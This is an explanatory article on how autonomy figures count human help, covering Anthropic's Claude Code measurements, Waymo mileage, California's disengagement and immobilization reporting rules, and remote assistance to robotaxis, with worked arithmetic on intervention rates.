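# How "without human intervention" is defined in measures of AI autonomy

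## What an autonomy figure counts

An autonomy figure is a published number for how much a system did without people, such as the miles a car drove with nobody at the wheel, the minutes a software agent worked before it stopped, or the share of customer conversations that AI settled. Companies and journalists often attach the phrase "without human intervention" to such numbers, but the phrase has no shared definition. People who build cars, robots, coding tools and theorem provers each count human help by their own rules, and the headline number usually appears without those rules.

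People use these figures to make decisions. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, the state vehicle regulator's case for revising its rules, describes one permit for testing with a test driver in the seat and another for testing without one, so the definition of a driver determines which permit a company needs. Buyers want to know how many staff a system will still require, and people judging AI risk want to know how much a system can do before anyone can stop it.

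Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches of unbroken work by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. Anthropic describes this as a measure of how long agents run "without human intervention". Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, counts 271.3 million miles "without a human driver" through June 2026, and also uses the phrase "fully autonomous operations". The trade site EVMagz described an earlier Waymo total as "without human intervention".

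The two figures treat a request for human input in opposite ways. The timed stretch of work ends when Claude Code asks its user a question, but Waymo still counts the miles when a car contacts a person remotely for information about a confusing scene, because the car has no human driver. The figures are also different statistics. Anthropic's 45 minutes is the 99.9th percentile, so only one stretch in a thousand is longer (the median is about 45 seconds), whereas Waymo's number is a sum.

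### The general form

A few terms make the comparison easier. A run is one attempt at a task, from the moment the system starts until it stops. Human help is anything a person does before, during or after a run without which the system would not have produced the reported result. An intervention is human help that arrives while the system is running, and each report decides which kinds of intervention to count. The denominator is whatever the report divides that count by, such as miles, hours, tasks or conversations. Most autonomy figures are then versions of one fraction:

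$$\text{intervention rate} = \frac{\sum_{r \in R} c(r)}{\sum_{r \in R} d(r)}$$

Here $R$ is the set of runs in the report, $c(r)$ is the number of counted interventions in run $r$, and $d(r)$ is what that run adds to the denominator. A robot that works for 20 hours and needs four counted interventions has a rate of 0.2 interventions per hour.

Published figures often rearrange the fraction or show only part of it. Miles per intervention inverts the fraction. A success share, such as the percentage of conversations that never reached a human agent, is the number of runs with $c(r) = 0$ divided by the number of runs. Waymo's mileage is only a denominator. The company adds up the distance of trips that it selected because nobody was driving, so the count of drivers is zero by construction, and the total gives no information about any other kind of help. Anthropic's figure measures the length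 of the gap between stops. The agent also stops when it finishes, so a short gap may only mean that the job was small.

Reporting miles per intervention instead of interventions per mile distorts comparisons. Waymo quotes an example about crashes from the RAVE checklist, a set of agreed research practices for comparing the crash rates of automated and human driving. One system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000. Another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both beat their benchmark by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer. The same arithmetic applies to interventions, and miles per intervention is undefined for a system with no counted interventions.

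### Six choices behind the number

Anyone calculating the fraction has to decide which acts count, who counts as a human helper, when help counts, what the denominator is, which runs to include, and who records and checks the result.

Autonomy rankings can reverse depending on which human acts count as intervention. A Claude Code user can supervise by approving each action in advance, or by letting the agent run and interrupting when something goes wrong. Anthropic found that experienced users approve less and interrupt more. Counting only interruptions would therefore make the agent of a beginner who checks every step appear more autonomous than an experienced user's.

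Deciding whose acts count means drawing a boundary around the system. The car industry's main vocabulary, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, has a category for a remote driver. It leaves out a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that cars should ignore a stop sign, and another motorist who flashes headlamps to encourage overtaking. That seems right, since human drivers get the same assistance. But J3016 also separates the driver from the dispatcher, who puts a driverless car into service and may well be on the company's payroll. A count of drivers therefore misses work that a count of staff would include.

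Whether human help counts as intervention can also depend on when it happens. Someone checks that a vehicle is ready before it sets off, and someone may have to fetch it afterwards. SAE International gives the example of a delivery vehicle on a closed campus that has a failure and parks itself at the roadside, after which a remote driver brings it back to the yard. Whether the remote driver's help counts depends on whether the run ended when the vehicle parked. The same problem arises with software. Anthropic warns that an agent that looks independent in the company's data may have its work reviewed by people later, where the company cannot observe it.

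An autonomy figure also depends on the unit in its denominator. For part of its study, Anthropic sampled individual tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as an edit to a file), and it notes that this gives extra weight to jobs with long chains of calls. A programming job with 200 edits weighs as much as 200 jobs of one call each. The unit in the numerator can vary too. In an example from Waymo, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, which can be counted as one crash or two crashed vehicles in 200 miles. The same police reports for the United States in 2022 give 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Similarly, if a warehouse operator frees two stalled robots with one command, the warehouse has to decide whether to count one intervention or two.

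The selection of runs is easy to overlook because it is often stated in a single adjective. "Rider-only" excludes every mile that Waymo drove with a human driver, and "interactive" restricts Anthropic's turn lengths to sessions with a user. Neither restriction is improper, and both companies state theirs. Still, if a company first removes the driver where its cars perform best, its driverless miles will be concentrated there, and the total will overstate how well the system performs overall.

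Methods of recording and checking these figures differ even within one company. Waymo takes its crash counts from reports that the US road safety regulator requires, and outsiders can check them against the regulator's published data. For remote help, it cites an independent audit that found its programme follows industry practice. The audit is evidence about procedure, but knowing how often the cars ask for help also requires a count. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, judge from the context of each tool call whether a person was involved. When staff checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right where it had found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. This error runs against the company's interest in showing autonomy. Because it overstates human involvement, the 73% of calls that appeared to have a person in the loop is an upper bound.

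### Driving terms that other fields borrow

Driving automation has the most developed vocabulary for dividing work between people and machines. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first set out this vocabulary in J3016 in 2014 and prepared the 2021 version jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. California's regulator has aligned its definitions with J3016.

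Measures of driving autonomy centre on the dynamic driving task, which SAE International defines as all the real-time functions needed to operate a vehicle in traffic, including steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The definition excludes strategic decisions about whether, when and where to travel, so a person can choose every destination without doing any of the task. Coding and mathematics have no agreed line between doing the work and directing it, which is one reason their autonomy figures are harder to interpret.

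An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can together perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis, though not necessarily everywhere. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed it, such as places, road types, weather, speeds, and hours of the day. When the system fails or leaves those conditions, either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the ADS brings the car to a stable stop, the "minimal risk condition". J3016 calls this response the fallback.

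The six levels of driving automation follow from who does what:

| Level | Name | Dynamic driving task | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System handles steering or speed; person does the rest | Person | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System handles steering and speed; person watches the road and supervises | Person | Limited |
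| 3 | Conditional driving automation | ADS | Person, who must be ready to respond | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | ADS | ADS | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | ADS | ADS | Unlimited |

SAE International treats the levels in the table as categories, although people often read them as a ranking of achievement. There are no fractional levels such as 2.5, and Level 4 is not meant to be better than Level 3. A level means little without the operating conditions it applies to. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is a much harder technical problem.

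A level also cannot serve as an autonomy figure, because it does not count anything that happened. The manufacturer assigns it according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. Human help affects the level only if the design relies on it. A feature designed to rely on a remote person to perform the fallback, even occasionally, is Level 3. A Level 4 feature on a test car remains Level 4 even though a test driver sits behind the wheel and intervenes when necessary.

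Scales for software agents also sort systems by the role left to the person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), whose work Anthropic cites, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer. Such scales have the same weakness as J3016 when used to measure human intervention, because a user whose role is to observe may in practice intervene constantly.

### Ability, permission and record

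SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" in J3016. It explains that robotics and AI researchers long used the word for systems with "the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently", but that looser usage then stretched it to cover almost any automation. Even the stricter definition combines ability and authority, though a system can have one without the other, and an autonomy figure usually measures something other than these two.

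An autonomy figure can count a system's ability, permission or record. Ability is whether the system could have done the task alone. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, uses "autonomy" in this sense, to mean the capacity to operate without external guidance. Permission is whether anyone allowed the system to act alone. Examples are a driverless testing permit and the Claude Code setting, off by default, that lets it act without asking for approval each time. Record is whether anyone did step in.

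A car can have a record of no interventions whether or not it is permitted or able to drive without a human. If a test driver sits through a whole day without touching the wheel, the record shows no interventions, but the car still had no permission to drive without the test driver. The record is stronger evidence of ability if the day's roads were difficult. J3016 gives the case of a person who has fallen asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car. That person is still the fallback by design, but the log will show no interventions because nobody was awake to make one.

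The opposite mistake is to read every intervention as a failure. When Anthropic grouped the reasons why people interrupted Claude Code, the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. But in 7% of cases users had received enough help to carry on alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the code. We can learn very little from those interruptions about what the agent could have done, though they are still recorded.

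Anthropic does draw one conclusion across all three, which is that people allow models less latitude than the models can handle. Part of its case is a comparison with an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile of Claude Code's working stretches was about 42 minutes. The conclusion may well be correct, but, as Anthropic acknowledges, the size of the gap can't be calculated from these two numbers. METR's hours measure how long a human would need, in a test with no human interaction, while Anthropic's minutes measure how long the model actually ran. A faster model would run for less time without being any less capable.

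Anthropic treats autonomy as a property of a deployment, which depends on the user and the product as well as the model. If a user insists on approving every command, the same model's measured autonomy changes, even though its ability does not.

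## Which driver takeovers counted in California's disengagement reports

From 2014 until 2026, companies that tested self-driving cars on California's public roads had to report each year how many miles the cars drove in autonomous mode and how often they "disengaged" from it. The press commonly used miles per disengagement to compare developers. Claims Journal (2020), an insurance trade publication, called the data a selective, self-reported snapshot and added that the American public had no other standardized measure of the technology.

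Unlike most measures of autonomy, California's disengagement figures used a legal definition of the event they counted, so it is possible to work out which takeovers a company had to report and which it could leave out.

### The definition, clause by clause

In the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement meant a deactivation of the autonomous mode in any of these circumstances:

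- a failure of the autonomous technology comes to light;
- the safe operation of the vehicle "requires" the test driver to switch the mode off and "take immediate manual control";
- in a driverless car, the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public requires deactivation.

California's disengagement reports counted only events in which autonomous mode was deactivated. They left out any help a car received while it stayed in autonomous mode, such as advice sent from a control room to a driverless car.

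A detected failure counted as a disengagement even if no one was in danger and no person acted. In October 2021, for example, a diagnostic function in a Pony.ai test car mistook a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location, and the ADS shut down, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. Within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown, the car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Each report had to name who or what started the disengagement: the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that human drivers started an average of 86% of the disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 reports.

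For most takeovers, the clause about safe operation determined whether they counted. A company could leave out takeovers made to end a shift, refuel or try another route. It could also leave out those made because a company rule required manual driving past schools, if the car could have driven past safely by itself. The need for control also had to be "immediate". A driver who sees roadworks far ahead and takes over well before reaching them has arguably not taken immediate control, even if the car could not have got through by itself.

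Some takeovers are hard to classify because the old definition does not specify whether "requires" depends on what the driver knew at the time or on what later analysis shows. For example, a test driver might grab the wheel when a cyclist swerves, and engineers might replay the sensor data that evening and conclude that the car had already begun to brake. Safety required the takeover based on what the driver knew, but not based on the replay. A company that preferred the replay could run each takeover through a simulator and report only those in which the simulated car crashed. The DMV seems to have had this in mind when it wrote the replacement rules. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to report system failures whatever simulations predict about the outcome, and the old definition contains no such sentence.

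Companies had to report to the DMV only the miles driven and the disengagements that met the definition. A takeover that a company classified as unnecessary for safety did not appear in its annual report, so nobody outside the company could tell how many it had excluded.

### The last published figures

The final reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in that period, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), and 4.192 million of those miles were driverless, according to the California State Assembly. The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) and CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025) give the state's totals for the previous two years.

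| Reporting year | Test miles | With a safety driver | Driverless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 to Nov 2023 | 9,068,861 | 5,801,069 | 3,267,792 |
| Dec 2023 to Nov 2024 | 4,498,066 | 3,945,171 | 552,895 |
| Dec 2024 to Nov 2025 | Over 9 million | Over 4.8 million (by subtraction) | 4.192 million |

Driverless test miles fell by five-sixths and then rose more than sevenfold. Swings that large are hard to explain by changes in the technology. Cruise, then one of the largest testers, lost its driverless permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and the next year's total no longer included its miles.

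Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, took the mileage and disengagement counts for three companies from the last set of DMV reports. Dividing these figures gives the two right-hand columns.

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 0.016 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 0.052 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 1.549 |

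The three figures add up to about 4.7 million miles, close to the state's total for cars with a safety driver, so they probably leave out driverless testing.

On these numbers, Zoox's cars went three times as far between disengagements as Waymo's. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If disengagements happen independently and at a steady rate, the 95% interval for miles per disengagement is about 39,000 to 99,000 for Zoox and about 16,600 to 22,400 for Waymo. But a small difference in how the companies classified takeovers could explain all of it. Zoox would have matched Waymo's rate with 63 disengagements instead of 20, so its lead would disappear if it had set aside 43 more takeovers (fewer than one a week) than Waymo would have in the same situations.

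No such adjustment would close the gap for Nuro, which would match Waymo only if about 236 of its 244 disengagements were excluded. Nuro's figure was worse than the year before, and Consumer Watchdog took it as a bad sign for the robotaxi that Nuro is developing with Uber and Lucid. That may be fair, but the figure covers few miles, and a company that reports every takeover would also look bad in this table.

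Comparing one company's figures over time is somewhat safer, since its rules for classifying takeovers may stay the same. The Robot Report lists 5,596 miles per disengagement for Waymo in 2017 and 11,017 in 2018, compared with 19,234 in the last reports. Zoox's figure rose from 283 to 1,923 and then to 60,682. Its 2018 figure comes from only 16 disengagements in 30,764 miles, but a rise of that size is hard to explain by changes in counting alone.

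### What miles per disengagement left out

The largest omission was commercial service. Companies did not have to report disengagements for cars running under a deployment permit, which allows a company to charge passengers. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. In the three reporting years that span the same period, all companies combined logged about 23 million test miles. Even if Waymo had driven all of those test miles, the reports would have left out more than 60% of its driving. The service has kept growing. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026.

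The exemption also changed what the reported number measured. Once a company moves its proven software and familiar streets into paid service, its test fleet is left to try new software and unfamiliar streets. Waymo's figure of 19,234 miles describes cars with a driver, though its paying customers ride without one. Its test cars may well disengage more often than its robotaxis would.

Companies also tested on different routes, and the reports did not give readers enough information to adjust for this. A company had to report the type of road for each disengagement, such as a freeway, rural road or street, but only the total monthly mileage for each vehicle. Without mileage by road type, readers could not calculate a separate disengagement rate for city driving. They also could not fairly compare the overall rate of a company that tested mostly on freeways with that of one that tested in a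 crowded city centre.

Companies judged their own takeovers in different ways, and this was publicly known. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams report different things. In its release on the last reports, the California DMV described them as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

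### Whether the count punished caution

Companies complained about the data for years, arguing in part that counting every takeover made companies with cautious drivers look worse. Suppose two companies with identical software each drive 100,000 miles on the same roads, and in each fleet the software makes five mistakes that a driver has to correct. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and they do so 25 times. The second tells its drivers to wait until they are certain, and they take over five times. If both report every takeover, the first gets 4,000 miles per disengagement and the second gets 20,000. The second company's result is five times higher, even though its cars are no better and its drivers took more risk.

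Under the legal definition, the first company could exclude its 20 precautionary takeovers on the grounds that safety did not require them, and the two figures would then match. But the company would be making that judgment itself, and nobody could check it. Counting every takeover would avoid relying on companies' judgment, but it would give them a reason to discourage drivers from taking over as a precaution.

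The U.S. Department of Transportation found that in some of the disengagements reported for 2022 and 2023, drivers had taken over "out of an abundance of caution". Companies that reported these may have hurt their own ranking by reporting more than the law required. It is less clear whether any company told its drivers to avoid taking over. Drivers started a high share of the disengagements, which suggests that they did not feel very inhibited, but the reports can't include takeovers that drivers were too reluctant to make.

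One argument for keeping a public count is that, without the reports, the public would have had to rely on whatever each company chose to announce. The companies that questioned the data were also the ones it exposed. For each disengagement, companies had to describe the facts, including weather, traffic and construction, in language that a non-technical person could follow. Those descriptions are useful even to readers who don't calculate disengagements per mile.

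*AB3061*, a bill from the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session, would have required companies to report disengagements in deployed cars as well as test cars starting in July 2025, each at the time the company identified it. This would have closed the largest gap in the data, but it would not have solved the problem of caution.

The objection about caution is a convincing argument against ranking companies by miles per disengagement, but a much weaker one against publishing the individual disengagements. The DMV could have required companies to report every takeover with the driver's reason, which would have let readers separate out the precautionary ones, but it chose to stop collecting disengagement reports.

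### The DMV's reasons and the text it repealed

New rules took effect on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures, immobilizations, hard braking and miles. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records support in the public consultation for replacing disengagements with system failures.

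The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* justifies the rule change by saying that stakeholders wanted to avoid "overreporting of routine, non-safety-related deactivations" and that the DMV concluded disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It inaccurately describes the old rule as having covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The DMV's February 2026 release described disengagements in a third way, as cases where the safety driver took control because of a technology failure "or other concern".

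| Wording | Driver takes over as a precaution | Driver takes over to end a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definition, California Code of Regulations | Counts only if safe operation required it | Does not count |
| February 2026 release, California DMV | Counts if caution is a "concern" | Does not count |
| Final Statement of Reasons, California DMV | Counts | Counts |

The DMV may have been describing what companies sent in, since some reports did include precautionary takeovers. If so, those companies were applying a broader test than the law set, and if others were not, comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Or the DMV may have summarised its own rule too loosely. In either case, its main complaint doesn't match the legal text well, because the definition already excluded routine interventions. The problem was that each company applied that exclusion in its own way, without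 showing how.

### What companies report now

The reports a company must file depend on its permit. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the deployment rules, and its *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, sets out the reporting schedule.

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures in which a person took over | Monthly | None | Quarterly, Level 3 only |
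| Immobilizations | None | Monthly | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None after the permit application |
| Miles in autonomous mode | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

These duties began for test permit holders on 26 August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect. The first quarterly reports from deployed fleets were due by 30 September. The last disengagement reports end in November 2025, so the regular record of takeovers has a gap of almost nine months.

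System failures are the closest equivalent to the old count. The full term, "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", means a malfunction in the ADS or another vehicle system that prevents the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving, including cases where its performance is degraded or inhibited. A company must report each time a test driver took over in response to such a failure, with the time, coordinates and cause. The same requirement covers takeovers in a deployed Level 3 car by the person who must be ready to respond.

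A takeover no longer counts if the driver acts before anything has gone wrong, which answers the objection about caution. But the new definition may also exclude some takeovers that mattered. Suppose, in the cyclist example, that every component works as designed but the software misjudges where the cyclist is heading, and the driver has to grab the wheel. The old clause on safe operation plainly covered that takeover, but the new rule covers it only if a bad decision by working software is a "malfunction". The list of causes that companies must choose from includes weather, construction and the actions of other road users, which favours a broad reading, but an engineer could still argue that nothing malfunctioned. Because companies now decide whether a malfunction prompted a takeover, rather than whether safety required it, a fall in reported events after August 2026 would not show that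 the cars had improved.

The hard-braking report measures braking by the ADS, not human help. It covers braking that takes at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) off the car's speed, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second. The report applies only on roads with a posted limit of 35 mph or more, which leaves out slower city streets.

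A sensor can record braking events without anyone having to judge whether they were necessary. Braking events are also relevant to rear-end collisions, which made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to a study cited by the California State Assembly. Companies must state what the ADS identified as the reason for braking, and they can choose "no recognized object."

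The mileage reports now include deployed cars, so the state can calculate rates per mile for commercial service. For deployed Level 4 robotaxis, the only regular count of human help is immobilizations, which can miss serious problems. In 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways after some drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A deployed car that drives into a construction zone and out again appears in the table only as mileage. The DMV can still learn of such a case through other sources, such as a crash report or the notices that police have been able to issue for traffic violations since July 2026.

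It is also unclear how much of the new data the public will see. The California DMV requires companies to supply a version with confidential business information removed, and this is the version that may be disclosed under the state's public records law.

### Whether remote advice can end an immobilization

California has good reason to count stalled cars. In 2023, San Francisco's transport authority told a state regulator that driverless cars were stopping in traffic for anywhere from minutes to hours. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV knew of such incidents only from social media and news reports.

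The California DMV defines an immobilization as when a driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue the dynamic driving task, and either "must be retrieved" or needs a human at the scene or a remote driver to drive it. The rule sets no minimum duration. A stop in a parking lane does not count, however long it lasts.

Suppose a robotaxi stalls in a traffic lane for twenty minutes, then drives off after a remote assistant suggests a path around the obstacle. This is not an immobilization under the definition, because nobody retrieved or drove the car. The rules define a remote assistant as someone who gives information or advice and does not drive. The California DMV supports this reading when it explains "manual intervention" as driving by a person at the scene or support from a remote driver. The reporting form also lists remote assistance among the efforts made to move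 a car before manual intervention.

However, one line in the rules suggests that a remote assistant's help does not rule out an immobilization. Companies must state how the car left the travel lane, and one permitted answer is "moved by command issued by the remote assistant". If such help did rule out an immobilization, it is hard to see when a company would give that answer. Perhaps it is for a car that a remote assistant directs to the kerb, where someone then collects it, or the DMV may regard a remote command as a form of retrieval. But the form measures a stop until a human or remote driver drives the car, which never happens if the car moves on advice alone.

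The definition determines what companies must report, so the better reading is that a stall does not count if advice alone resolves it. A company that reads the form more broadly will report more immobilizations than a competitor with the same cars. The Assembly's own examples raise the same difficulty. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped on the roads. The paper adds that the cars ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot. Any car that did so without a human driver or a retrieval crew would not count as immobilized, even though it had blocked the road. In the other example, activists put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars in 2023. If a passer-by removes the cone by hand and the car drives away, the company probably has nothing to report.

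## When remote advice to a driverless car counts as help

J3016 distinguishes remote advice from remote driving, and California's count of stalled cars treats the two differently. The distinction also lets companies describe every mile as driverless while keeping people on duty around the clock to help their cars.

### Advice and control

In J3016, remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. Remote driving, which other fields call teleoperation, is direct control of the vehicle's movements from a distance. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) gives the example of a driverless vehicle that has to make a passing manoeuvre. The vehicle is Level 3 if a remote person drives it through the manoeuvre, and Level 4 if the person sends instructions that the vehicle carries out itself.

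The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group linked to SAE, wrote guidance partly because people kept confusing remote assistance with remote driving. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) limits remote assistance to guidance, suggestions and recommendations, without direct control. BSI (2023), the British standards body, adapts its definition from J3016 and excludes the dynamic driving task, the fallback and any urgent safety intervention from remote assistance. Some companies build the limit into the vehicle. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora designed its driverless trucks so that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate them remotely.

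Advice can still determine where a car goes. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes agents who tell a car that a lane is closed, ask it to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path for it to follow. J3016 counts manoeuvre planning as part of the dynamic driving task, so a person who draws a path around a lorry seems to be doing some of the driving. The companies answer that the ADS checks every proposal and can reject it, so it never gives up the task. If the ADS accepted every proposal, drawing a path would differ little from steering along it.

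### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a Waymo car comes to roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The ADS sends a question, such as which lane the cones are meant to close, and Waymo's software assigns it to an available agent with the right certification. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can replay earlier events. Waymo's letter to US Senator Edward Markey gives the average time between question and answer as "a matter of seconds".

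Meanwhile the ADS keeps performing the dynamic driving task, though the car may be stopped. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that its cars usually make such requests while stationary or at very low speed. If the scene clears before anyone answers, the car drives on without help.

If an answer arrives, the ADS compares it with what the sensors currently show, then follows it, waits or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. The agent then returns to a general pool and may next help a car in another city. If the car remains stuck, Waymo can send a roadside crew to collect it.

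This exchange could count as one intervention or none. A company could count every question, only the questions a person answered, or only the answers that changed what the car did. In the AVSC guidance, a car sends a question when it meets circumstances beyond what it was designed to handle. Waymo says its cars also send questions as an extra safeguard when the ADS could confidently proceed. A log of questions alone would therefore combine these extra checks with situations the car wasn't designed to handle.

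Remote agents sometimes also give a car permission. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told Markey that its agents suggest or approve driving choices that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. Waymo's cars don't normally cross private driveways, but in one of the company's examples an agent guides a car into one to let a truck through a narrow street. The car may have been able to make that move and needed only permission.

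### What seven companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff. In one, he asked how often cars open remote assistance sessions, per mile or per trip, and what proportion of sessions result in human input that changes the driving plan. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the replies, found that none of the companies disclosed how often remote staff help.

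| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Reply on how often they help |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | The frequency "varies" |
| May Mobility | No | The rate keeps changing, and figures would mislead |
| Motional | No | No rate, but the types of request have changed |
| Nuro | No | No figure |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Left the question out |
| Waymo | No, apart from an unused 2 mph tool | The rate per mile has fallen, but no figure |
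| Zoox | No | No figure |

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that said its remote staff may drive a car. In its letter, Tesla says its operators can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, and reboot its systems. When everything else has failed, they can take direct control of a car that is stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has built a tool that would let a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, but it says nobody has used the tool outside training.

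A car's level of automation depends on whether its design relies on a person for the fallback, so Tesla's use of remote driving as a last resort does not automatically make its cars Level 3. If the automated driving system has already brought the car to a safe stop, the remote driver is only recovering it. If the car has stopped somewhere dangerous and needs a person to get it out, the remote driver looks much more like part of the fallback. Tesla says remote driving is for moving a vehicle that may be in "a compromising position", which could describe either case.

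The difference also affects how much delay a system can tolerate. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for advice. Waymo reports typical one-way delays of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines. Motional's signals take about 300 milliseconds to get from car to agent, which would be a serious problem for someone steering but matters much less for someone answering a question sent by a parked car.

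May Mobility argued that, without standard definitions, the companies' figures "aren't comparable and could be misleading". The letters show that the companies do count differently. Aurora starts recording a session when a specialist opens the software, whereas Waymo counts a request from the moment the ADS makes it. If a vehicle no longer needs help by the time anyone looks, Waymo's method would count the request and Aurora's might not. Tesla's operators also take calls from riders, and it is unclear whether those calls belong in the total.

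The lack of a standard definition is a reason for companies to publish their own definitions with their figures. A company's trend would still be informative if its definition stayed the same, and the industry is unlikely to agree on a standard for figures that nobody publishes. May Mobility also called the figures confidential, an objection that would apply even if a standard existed.

Motional came closest to giving data. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual static obstacles, and the share is now about 6%. The need for help may have fallen sharply, but the shares alone don't establish this. The total number of interactions fell by about 89% if all other kinds held steady, but if the total held steady, the other kinds rose more than ninefold.

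### The one company that gave a rate

*The New York Times* reported that staff intervened to assist Cruise's cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. In November 2023, weeks after Cruise lost its driverless permit in California, its then chief executive, Kyle Vogt, responded on Hacker News that remote staff assisted the cars 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban areas. He said the newspaper's figure measured how often cars opened a remote-assistance session, and that cars resolved many sessions themselves before a person looked. Cruise told CNBC that a session began roughly every four to five miles.

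The same fleet can average one remote session every four or five miles and still spend only 2% to 4% of its time in sessions. At an assumed average speed of 10 mph, a car covers five miles in half an hour, so a session taking up 2% to 4% of that time would last 36 to 72 seconds. The first figure suggests constant supervision and the second suggests occasional help, so a company or a critic with both numbers can cite whichever supports their case.

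Cruise's robotaxi service no longer exists, so its rate is of historical interest. The rate shows that a robotaxi company could produce such numbers, and that readers needed an explanation of what a session was to understand them.

### A bound from Waymo's staffing

Waymo keeps its request rate confidential, but it has published enough about its staff to put a limit on the time they spend helping. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty at any moment, as of 17 February 2026. It also gives over 4 million miles and over 400,000 rides a week. A week has 168 hours, so:

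$$70 \times 168 = 11{,}760 \text{ agent-hours a week}$$

$$\frac{4{,}000{,}000 \text{ miles}}{11{,}760 \text{ agent-hours}} \approx 340 \text{ miles per agent-hour}$$

$$\frac{11{,}760 \times 60 \text{ agent-minutes}}{400{,}000 \text{ trips}} \approx 1.8 \text{ agent-minutes per trip}$$

Waymo's cars therefore drove at least 340 miles for each hour that an agent was on duty, and each trip used at most about 1.8 minutes of an agent's time. Both limits include time agents spent waiting for requests, so the time they spent helping must have been lower. They also include work that has little to do with driving, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean. The count of 70 agents is approximate. With 75, the results would be 317 miles and 1.9 minutes.

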